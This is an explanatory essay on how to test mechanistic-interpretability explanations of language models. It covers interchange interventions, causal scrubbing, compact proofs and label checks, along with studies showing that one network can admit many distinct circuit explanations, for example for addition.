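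The test becomes informative again if researchers restrict the alignment in advance, so that it is too simple to carry out the program's calculation itself. For example, they can allow only rotations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a related restriction, in which the maps between a network's activations and its simplified representation must be linear and must never lengthen a vector, so they cannot turn a small difference into a large one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents a variable, so each variable also needs its own separate part of the network.

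Because rotations are linear, they can miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

For the comparison of lengths, a researcher could keep the rotations but train them on millimetres, centimetres and metres, and test them on kilometres. Repeating the search on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the 89.1% the search can produce without any learned mechanism.

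## How much explanatory power a summary keeps

A summary of hundreds of units loses information by leaving some units out, treating different units in a group as alike, and using labels that only partly match what the units do. Interchange accuracy does not separate these three losses, so researchers also use other measures.

### What a group total leaves out

Suppose three neurons add 3, 2 and −1 to the logit of the correct answer, and a summary groups them together, with a total of 4. The total correctly predicts the direct effect of removing the whole group. But a reader who assumes that the neurons contribute equally would expect removing any one of them to lower the logit by about 1.3, when removing the third raises it by 1.

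The variation in the contributions $w_i$ splits into a part between groups and a part within them:

$$\sum_i (w_i-\bar w)^2 = \sum_g n_g(\bar w_g-\bar w)^2 + \sum_g\sum_{i\in g}(w_i-\bar w_g)^2$$

Here $\bar w$ is the overall average, and $n_g$ and $\bar w_g$ are the size and average of group $g$. A summary that reports only group averages keeps only the first term on the right. If a second group has contributions of 1, 0 and −1, the summary keeps 20% of the variation. Dividing the same six neurons into (3, 2, 1) and (0, −1, −1) keeps 80%. Six groups of one neuron would keep all the variation without summarizing anything, so the comparison is fair only between groupings with the same number of groups. The comparison also covers only one prompt, because contributions change with the input.

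Real models contain such opposing units. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two main neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. Many of the other units it examined, which promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, worked against the correct verdict. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B normally contributed −2.1 to the logit margin (summed over a true and a false version of each statement), but its contribution rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the main neurons' signal.

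For moderate changes, a straight line described these responses well:

$$E = c + \gamma\lambda$$

$E$ is a unit's contribution and $\lambda$ is the strength of the main neurons' signal, normally 1 and −1 when the signal points to the opposite verdict. Of 81 units that the main neurons can influence, 52 had a reliably negative $\gamma$ and 16 a reliably positive one. These proportions depend on how Ahmad and colleagues chose the units, but a group labelled "words for true and false" would clearly mix supporting units with opposing ones.

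The members of such a group also depend on one another. Suppose the neuron contributing −1 in the first example does so only in response to the neuron contributing 3. Removing the stronger neuron then also removes the −1, so the total falls by 2 instead of 3, and an ablation experiment underestimates that neuron's direct contribution.

### Replacing activations with predictions

A substitution test checks whether a summary contains enough information to keep the model working. The researcher replaces each unit's activation with the value that its label or formula predicts, then lets the rest of the network run normally. The score compares the result with two other runs:

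$$S = \frac{m(\hat a)-m(\bar a)}{m(a)-m(\bar a)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's performance when it runs with the predicted activations $\hat a$, the real activations $a$, or their averages $\bar a$. If the model answers 90% of prompts correctly with real activations, 10% with averages and 70% with predictions, the score is 0.75. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for the inputs to GPT-J's neurons kept about the same share. A label such as "harmful request" doesn't specify an activation, so someone has to turn it into predicted activations before running the test.

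Replacing a model's MLPs with a transcoder is a substitution test of the features before they are grouped. Ameisen and colleagues ran this test on their 18-layer model and got the 50% match, even though the transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was only about 11.5%. Small errors in each layer can add up and change the model's answer.

A stricter substitution explains each neuron by a single feature. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tested this with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that rebuilds the activations of several layers from one set of features. In one MLP layer of a small story-writing model, the paper kept only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron for each token. This preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered. Retraining the crosscoder with a penalty for features that act on the same neuron raised this to 63%.

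### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a test that doesn't require numerical predictions. It needs only an account of which inputs should be interchangeable for each part of the network. Suppose an account of addition has one group for the last digit of the sum and another for the range it falls in, such as 90 to 99, and treats all other units as irrelevant. The test then works as follows:

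1. Choose a sum, such as 36 + 59.
2. Replace the last-digit group's activations with those from another sum that ends in 5, such as 12 + 13.
3. Replace the range group's activations with those from another sum between 90 and 99, such as 50 + 41.
4. Replace all other activations with those from a random sum.
5. Check whether the model still answers 95, and repeat for many sums.

If the account also specifies how each group gets its information, causal scrubbing works backwards and makes the same kind of swap at every earlier step. It makes all the permitted swaps at once and tests whether performance stays the same, whereas an interchange intervention usually tests whether one swap changes the answer as predicted. A score of 100% means the model's loss is unchanged, and 0% corresponds to the loss after shuffling the correct answers.

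Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. According to the account, two attention heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third head checks the nesting. The account recovered 88% of performance when it included details of how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it instead included details about the third head, and 72% when it included both.

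The most detailed account isn't necessarily the worst, because more detail allows more swaps, which expose more mistakes. Here, the swaps combine activations from up to 51 inputs. An account that treats every connection as important allows no swaps and scores 100%, so scores are hard to compare unless the accounts are about equally detailed.

The test can also help improve an account. Some attention heads, called induction heads, continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. A simple version of this account recovered 35% of performance in a two-layer model. It recovered 86% after Redwood Research added several pathways to the account, including one that lets the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

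Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. It also swaps activations only when they have exactly equal values under the account, which makes it hard to apply to a continuous quantity such as size. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) adds that the number of paths to test can grow exponentially with the complexity of the account.

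*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as more permissive than full causal abstraction, but it is still hard for good accounts to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that its circuits are not fully faithful under causal scrubbing, even though the researchers trained the models to be easy to interpret. They used mean ablation instead. A developer of causal scrubbing later wrote that they were "pretty confused" about what its scores mean, but that a score of around 95% would have seemed like good evidence for an account.

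### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

These tests use a sample of inputs, whereas a compact proof covers all of them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running such a model on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy. A good explanation of the model should make it possible to guarantee nearly the same accuracy with much less calculation, so the amount of calculation required is one measure of the explanation's quality.

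Each model has a single attention head, which attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that relied on this account to different degrees. They assumed that anything a proof left unexplained would take the worst possible value, so the result would be a true lower bound.

| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
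| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The last method takes about 67 million times less calculation than running every input, but its guarantee is 30 percentage points lower. The guarantee drops because the proof has to allow for the worst member of each group, not because the models are less accurate. At a fixed proof length, models that fitted the account more closely tended to have higher guarantees, which is a reason to use the guarantee as a measure of the account's quality.

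Worst-case assumptions become a serious problem when errors combine. Gross and colleagues approximated several weight matrices by their main components, which introduced a small error in each. They had no account of how these errors interact, so they had to assume the most harmful combination, which made their guarantee useless.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found the same gap in networks that use the Pizza algorithm. In their main network, 512 neurons approximate the integral that doubles a midpoint's angle:

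$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $c$ is a possible answer, $k$ is a frequency, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each neuron supplies one value of $\phi$ and acts as a rectangle under the curve. Because the curve's slope has a known limit, Yip and colleagues could bound the error of every rectangle without running the network on any input. They proved that the relative error in the nonlinear part of the calculation is at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is 0.03 to 0.05. Errors in neighbouring rectangles can cancel, but this method of proof can't include that, so a loose bound is weak evidence against an explanation.

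Nobody has yet used this approach to prove a useful guarantee for a whole language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how to construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, so researchers would not have to write one by hand for each model. The bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but not for the full model. Part of the error arises because the proof treats each feature separately, even when several act on the same neuron.

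*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that compact proofs assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a different measure, description length, which adds the length of the description of a model's structure to the length of the interpretations of its parts. Merging two supernodes doesn't always reduce this total, because the diagram gets shorter but an accurate label for the merged group may need more words.

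*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for at least one input. The theorem measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes the same function, so no shorter program can match the model on every input. This measure does not depend on the number of weights, so a large network that performs modular addition perfectly can still have a short, exact description of its outputs.

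### What circuit tracing measured

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much explanatory power their method loses at several stages. They first looked at pruning, using the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which their model completes with "SG". The completeness score here counts input from pruned nodes as unexplained, like input from error nodes.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
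|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 reduces its explanatory power only slightly, but cutting it from 55 to 27 reduces it by 12 percentage points. These figures come from a single prompt. They also apply to the simplified copy of the model, so a completeness of 0.87 doesn't mean the graph explains 87% of the original model's behaviour.

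Two other measurements compare the graph with the original model. The rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted and actual feature effects shows that the graph is fairly good at identifying the larger effects. The correlation doesn't test whether the graph predicts the direction of those effects, because both quantities are absolute values.

For the other measurement, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in the copy and in the original model, then compared how later layers changed. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error about 0.4. Agreement got worse with each further layer, and the copy became especially unreliable about the size of the changes. They suspect this is because the copy keeps the normalization factors fixed. An arrow between neighbouring layers is therefore more reliable than a prediction about effects many layers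 later.

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the final supernode diagrams are sufficient to produce the answer. These diagrams often leave out necessary but "boring" features, such as those that recognize a prompt as a maths problem, so a low score would partly reflect a deliberate omission. That is a fair reason, but without the measurement nobody knows how much of the computation for 36 + 59 the published diagram retains. They suggest comparing related prompts and setting aside the features that all the prompts share. A researcher could then leave those features running and test the rest of the diagram.

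### Checking labels against activations

A group can contain the right units and still have a misleading label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares several ways to test labels. The feature that Ameisen and colleagues first labelled "sum ends in 5" illustrates how much the results of these tests can differ. Suppose the feature is active whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 1,000 end in 5, and the feature is active on only 200 of those.

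| Test | Result for "sum ends in 5" |
|---|---|
| Share of the feature's active cases that fit the label | 100% |
| Overlap: cases with both, divided by cases with either | 20% |
| Correlation between the label and the activity | 0.43 |

The label would seem perfect if we looked only at the strongest activations. The other tests reveal the problem because they include cases such as 7 + 8, where the label applies but the feature is inactive. For ordinary text or images, such tests require judging many more examples. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduced the estimated cost of one study of vision neurons from $108,000 to $720, partly by choosing more carefully which images to show human raters.

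*LINE* (2026) describes a more direct check, which uses an image generator to remove only the labelled object from a picture. The activation of a neuron labelled "volcano" fell almost to zero when the volcano was removed, and the same happened to a steam train neuron when the train was removed. This shows that the volcano neuron was not responding to the rest of the landscape in that picture.

None of these tests shows what a unit contributes to the answer. The readability scores for automatically made groups have the same limitation.

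### High scores for poor summaries

Large groups make high scores easy to get. A single group containing every neuron, labelled "does addition", would preserve the model's behaviour completely. The digit groups that Baeumel and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B are less extreme, but they cover about 60% of the neurons in a layer. A score should therefore be reported with the number and size of the groups.

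An average score can also hide systematic failures. Suppose a summary of addition omits all the neurons needed for results of 180 or more. It would fail on 190 of the 10,000 two-number sums and could still score 98%.

Another problem is choosing only prompts that the model gets right. Ahmad and colleagues used only statements that the models judged correctly, Ameisen and colleagues restricted their test of the transcoder in the same way, and Nikankin and colleagues searched for arithmetic neurons using correct answers. On such prompts, leaving out a neuron that opposes the answer improves the result. In the example with contributions of 3, 2 and −1, a summary that omits the third neuron gives a total of 5 instead of 4, or 125% of the real effect. Redwood Research gives a similar warning about parts of a network that suppress a heuristic where it doesn't apply. Where the heuristic works, those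 parts only do harm, so ignoring them makes an incomplete account look better.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method can strongly affect a circuit's score.

A summary can closely match a model's outputs and still describe the wrong algorithm. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the logits and the Pizza formula only 86%, although the network uses the Pizza algorithm. Weaker signals at twice the main frequencies compensate where the Pizza algorithm does poorly, so the final outputs resemble the Clock's.

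### Choosing a measure

The most relevant measure for predicting a model's answers is a substitution test on ordinary prompts, including those the model gets wrong. If rare failures matter and the model is small enough, a compact proof can add a guarantee.

Predicting the effect of an edit is harder, because what each member of a group does can't be worked out from the group's total. The test should change individual units as well as whole groups, and compare the direction and size of the effect with the prediction. Interchange interventions are also useful, since they test for a particular new answer.

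A researcher looking for hypotheses can accept weaker evidence. A completeness score can identify graphs that leave too much unexplained to be worth reading, and a label based on a few strong activations can suggest an experiment. Such a hypothesis then needs its own test. The developer of causal scrubbing who had come to doubt its scores proposed checking whether the explanation helps someone construct inputs that make the model fail.

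## Whether different groupings give incompatible accounts

Two summaries of the same network can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose one researcher groups a model's addition neurons by whether they promote even or odd results, and another groups the same neurons by whether they promote results below 100 or larger ones. The two groupings have no group in common, but combining them gives four smaller groups, such as the neurons that promote even results below 100. Each original group consists of two of these, so the four groups are a common refinement of both groupings, and both summaries can be true.

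Any two ways of dividing a set have a common refinement, so finding one is no evidence that either summary is correct. Two summaries can conflict only through their claims about the groups. Suppose the first researcher claims that the even-result neurons affect only whether the answer is even, and the second claims that the small-result neurons affect only the answer's size. At least one claim must be wrong if a neuron belongs to both groups, because removing it would change only whether the answer is even according to the first claim, and only the answer's size according to the second.

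Accounts also conflict if they put the same step in different places, for example if one places the calculation of the last digit in layer 18 and the other in layer 24. Both can still be right unless they claim that the step happens nowhere else, because a network may do the same thing twice. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, similarly call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Accounts of different behaviours, or at different levels of detail, don't conflict by this definition.

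### Three accounts of addition

Researchers have summarized addition in language models as a bag of neuron types, as a graph of feature pathways, and as rotation on a helix.

| Account | Main model | Steps between the numbers and the answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of neuron types | Llama3-8B | Mostly unspecified | Removing the neurons whose rules fit a sum makes the model get it wrong |
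| Feature pathways | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Operand features, lookup-table features, sum features | Disrupting the last-digit path leaves the rough size intact |
| Rotation on a helix | GPT-J | The helices for the two numbers combine into one for the sum | Moving a number along its helix changes the answer to match |

The bag and the helix are the easiest to compare, because researchers have applied both to GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

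All three accounts involve remainders and rough size. The helix's period-10 circle holds the same information as the "sum ends in 5" features and the last-digit neurons. Its straight part holds the same kind of information as the range neurons and the rough-size features. The pathway and helix accounts also suggest the same kind of mistake, an answer that is off by 10 but has the right last digit. In the pathway account, this would happen if the size estimate were too far off. Most of GPT-J's wrong answers are of this kind, and Kantamneni and Tegmark trace them to the period-10 pattern in its logits.

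One neuron can also fit two of the accounts at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the input to each neuron in GPT-J as a sum of waves. Take this combination of waves with periods 10, 5 and 2:

$$g(d)=\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10}+\cos\frac{2\pi d}{5}+\cos\frac{2\pi d}{2}$$

For whole numbers, $g(d)$ is 3 when $d$ is a multiple of 10 and at most 0.5 otherwise. If a neuron's input is $g(a-6)+g(b-9)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, then the input is 6 when $a$ ends in 6 and $b$ ends in 9, and at most 3.5 otherwise. A neuron that is active only when this input exceeds 4 is a lookup-table unit for 6 + 9. Finding waves in the neurons' inputs therefore doesn't rule out a lookup step.

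The accounts differ more clearly on features for written patterns, such as "starts with 51". This pattern covers 51 and 510 to 519, and no simple combination of the helix's four periods and straight line picks out exactly those numbers. But these features have little influence on Haiku's sums, so they are weak evidence against the helix as an account of addition.

The bag of heuristics also lacks the intermediate steps of the other two accounts, but this doesn't contradict those accounts, since Nikankin and colleagues did not trace how the neurons affect one another. Similarly, the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues isolated in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B could belong to a larger collection of neurons with various rules.

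The researchers' comments on each other's work are consistent with this reading. Ameisen and colleagues keep the word "heuristics" but describe a graph of them instead of a bag. Kantamneni and Tegmark contrast their Clock algorithm with a set of heuristics, but accept that it "could be one method of an ensemble". Baeumel and colleagues likewise treat heuristic neurons as possible fragments of their digit circuits, not as a rival explanation.

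The digit circuits fit less well with Haiku's rough-size path. If a model stored the approximate sum as one quantity, replacing that quantity should change the hundreds and tens digits together. In Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues could often change one of these digits without the other. They also copied the tens group from 347 + 482, where 4 + 8 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. The answer that gained the most probability was 528, which omits the carry, rather than 628, which includes it.

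But Llama and Haiku may work differently. The way a model splits numbers into tokens also changes its task. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. When it was about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer, Baeumel and colleagues found no units circuit, and the hundreds circuit took up 70 to 90% of the neurons in each of the later layers. A conflict between two accounts is clearest when both describe the same model at the same token position.

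### A swap that would separate them

The accounts conflict most on how a model combines the two numbers. GPT-J is a good model for testing this because its weights are public and it seems to combine them in layers 14 to 18. A researcher could select the neurons in those layers that are most active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, then replace their activations with those from another sum with the same answer.

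For 36 + 59, the replacement activations could come from 33 + 62, which is also 95. Neurons that represent only the result should have nearly the same activations in both runs, so replacing them should leave the answer unchanged. Neurons that look up 6 + 9 would switch off. Repeating the test on 36 + 58 with activations from 33 + 61, and on 37 + 58 with activations from 34 + 61, would distinguish the remaining possibilities.

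| If the selected neurons | 36 + 59 | 36 + 58 | 37 + 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| respond to the result | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| respond to a first number ending in 6 | disturbed | disturbed | unchanged |
| look up 6 + 9 | disturbed | unchanged | unchanged |
| carry out part of a rotation | disturbed | disturbed | disturbed |

The first two rows are the kinds of neuron in the bag of heuristics. The third is the pathway account's lookup step, and disturbing it should leave the answer's approximate size intact. The neurons in the last row help to add many pairs of digits, so disturbing them should cause errors across many sums.

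The experiment would need a control with the same number of other neurons, and repetitions with other pairs of digits. If none of the sums changed, backup neurons outside the group could also be the cause. Evidence for a lookup step would count against Kantamneni and Tegmark's suspicion that GPT-J uses trigonometric identities, but not against the helix as a description of how GPT-J represents numbers, since a lookup neuron can read its inputs from the helix.

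### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues could come close to listing all possible accounts of how very small networks compute something, which researchers can't do for addition in GPT-J. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first looked for every circuit that gives the right answers without the rest of the network, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations. They found about 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

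They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that match its variables. They listed 56 ways to build "exclusive or" from simpler gates, tried two of them, and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, some for each algorithm.

Some of the labels may be less incompatible than they look. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are true. The neuron is an OR gate if we count it as on above 0.3, and an AND gate if we count it as on above 0.7. A finer label, the number of true inputs, covers both. The OR and AND labels also lead to different predictions. If we copy the activation from a run with one true input into a run with two, nothing should change under the OR label, but the gate should switch off under the AND label.

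Interventions could therefore eliminate some of the 45,543 labellings, which only had to fit the network's ordinary runs. But more than one explanation would remain, because the 159 alignments had already passed an intervention test. That test was easier than it would be in a language model because, apart from added noise, the network has only four possible inputs, which make 16 combinations of base and source.

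The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. The true numbers are higher, because Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that include most of the network. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates.

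In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. This network is still far from a language model, which uses the same neurons for many tasks.

### Different circuits, same accuracy

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by writing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, plus a mixed control. If a model used different mechanisms for rare and common words, the circuits for these bands should do different things.

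To find the circuits, they used an algorithm called ACDC. It tries removing the connections between attention heads and MLPs one by one, and drops a connection if the output barely changes without it. They ran it three times for each model and condition, with new words each time, and obtained 75 circuits.

The circuits looked different, but in the largest model most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency. Two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of all the edges that either contained, and two from the same band shared only 38%.

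Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences matter by adding the edges that ACDC had found for only one condition to the edges common to all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81 to 97% of the gain on the condition the edges came from. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions recovered 99% of the accuracy missing with the common edges alone.

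They also checked that the method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determines whether the model should copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorized table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped much less than repeated circuits for the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models again found broad transfer between frequency bands.

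The interchange tests are less convincing. Swapping the residual stream between bands gave the predicted word at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. These scores come from late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the stream may already contain the answer. The swap would then work even if the model had computed the answer in two different ways.

Whole circuits weren't fully interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands had 92% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the two common bands had 72% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and included most of the edges in the others.

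### Circuits that depend on the analyst

Two months later, in *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion about GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. Mahale asked whether two competent auditors would produce the same explanation for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

The study crossed seven choices an analyst has to make, including the ablation method, the performance measure and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly uses and how large it is. The flip rate measures how often two randomly chosen analyses disagree:

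$$F = 1-\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{n_c-1}{N-1}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of analyses, out of $N$, that give statement $c$. The flip rate was 73.2%. The performance measure was the most influential choice, but holding it fixed reduced the flip rate only to 59.4%. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

The most common statement, produced by 41% of the analyses, described a large circuit mainly in early layers, and the next, at 28%, described a small circuit mainly in late layers. Mahale regards these as contradictory. They would be if each were meant to describe the whole mechanism, but the small circuit could also be the last part of the large one. A fairer comparison uses only circuits of equal size and leaves size out of the statement. It gave a flip rate of 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. So the analyses find something real, but auditors would still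 often disagree about where it is.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits at least behave alike. Two circuits gave the same verdict (both right or both wrong) on 60.3% of prompts on average. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' mistakes were unrelated. Kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, contrary to what Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia.

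### Why the two studies disagree

The circuits in the two studies differ greatly in quality. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy was as low as about 51%. Circuits that can't do the task don't count as alternative explanations of how the model does it.

The search method may be part of the reason. Mahale used methods that estimate each edge's importance from gradients. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried one of these methods, it recovered only 2 to 15% of the larger models' accuracy at the circuit sizes where ACDC recovered 79 to 99%. Mahale's rule for accepting circuits also kept nearly every circuit for one performance measure but discarded 63 to 78% of those for the other three, so that measure supplied about half of the final set.

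Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly changed the words in the prompts and kept the method fixed, whereas Mahale mostly changed the method. The studies also used different models and tasks.

Poor circuits cannot be the whole explanation, because Mahale's kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes where accuracy reached about 95%. At that accuracy, a low kappa means the circuits' few mistakes fall on different prompts. The transfer tests in Pythia would not detect this, since they compare average accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that circuits in the larger models agreed on 78 to 93% of individual prompts, but two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% even if their mistakes were unrelated ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$).

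Both results could therefore hold for the same set of circuits. Any of the accurate circuits might explain why a model is usually right, but they could still differ on which prompts it gets wrong. Calculating kappa for the Pythia circuits and repeating the transfer test with only Mahale's accurate circuits would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### How many of twelve neurons are necessary

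Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied small groups of neurons instead of whole circuits. The study started from a Goodfire demonstration in which a large Qwen model was given a riddle about who killed the father of the Lion King's main character. Removing 18 neurons changed the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". This showed that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether other neurons could have had the same effect.

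Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets. The questions had two steps, as in the riddle, where the model must identify Simba before naming Scar. Copying the neurons' activations from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" should push the model towards the intermediate answer, "Simba". In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, copying activations in this way made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

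The whole group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, the smallest sufficient subset had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons were each sufficient.

Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence was lower. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the difference between the logits of the correct and intermediate answers. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. This result is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at some of the data.

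Arithmetic explains part of the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons can change the answer, and the 12 contain two non-overlapping sets of five. If the margin is 4, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. When effects add up like this, non-overlapping alternatives can exist only if the whole group's effect is more than twice the margin. The actual effects were close to additive, although groups tended to have slightly less effect than the sum of their members' effects. Whether a group looks unique therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as its mechanism.

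In another experiment, the same neurons appeared important under one ablation method and unimportant under another. A smaller Qwen model chose between two options for a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin between the options by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions barely changed it. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model depended on a constant signal that carried no detectable information about the country.

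"These neurons matter" and "these neurons carry no information about the country" can both be true, because they describe the results of different interventions. The 27% is not evidence that the neurons store facts about France. The same check gave a different result for the two-step questions, where activations from another question also disrupted the answer. Yavuz therefore recommends using activations from another question as a control, in addition to random neurons.

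These results apply only to the 12 neurons selected for each question, at the last token position. The model may have further alternatives among the neurons Yavuz left out.

### Replies to the case against uniqueness

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues point to the debate about dormant pathways, in which Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that it can predict and control a model's behavior. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and predict the same experimental results.

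This reply is enough for someone whose plans don't depend on which explanation is right. But if two explanations put a step in different places in the network, an engineer who wants to disable that step has to know which is correct, or whether both are.

Stricter criteria could reduce the number of candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues argue that preferring the smallest circuit is not enough, because it left more than one explanation in their networks and because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. They suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states, including a causal reason for leaving parts out. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs find, which raised accuracy in Pythia by about five percentage points. Mahale proposes that analysts list all defensible settings in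 advance and accept a claim only if a fixed share of those settings, such as 80%, leads to it.

Repeated analyses may agree because they share a bias, so agreement doesn't prove that an account is correct. Criteria also help only if the analysis is restricted. For example, if any nonlinear alignment between an algorithm and the network is allowed, almost any algorithm can pass an interchange test. Accounts built from learned features can also differ because two dictionaries for the same model can contain largely different features.

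Several explanations may also survive because the network really does the same thing in more than one way. Two accounts that each describe one sufficient path are then both correct but incomplete. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether the Pythia models do this. Their circuits could also differ because the search algorithm has to choose between nearly equivalent edges.

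To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to remove the alternatives together as well as separately. If a model still works when either path is removed but fails when both are, the redundancy is in the model. The six neurons behind "an" in Llama-3.1-8B showed this pattern. For addition, a researcher could remove the lookup units for a pair of digits, then the directions that encode the sum on the helix, and then both. If each removal alone did little harm and the combination did a lot, the model would have two partly independent ways to reach the answer, and both accounts could be correct.
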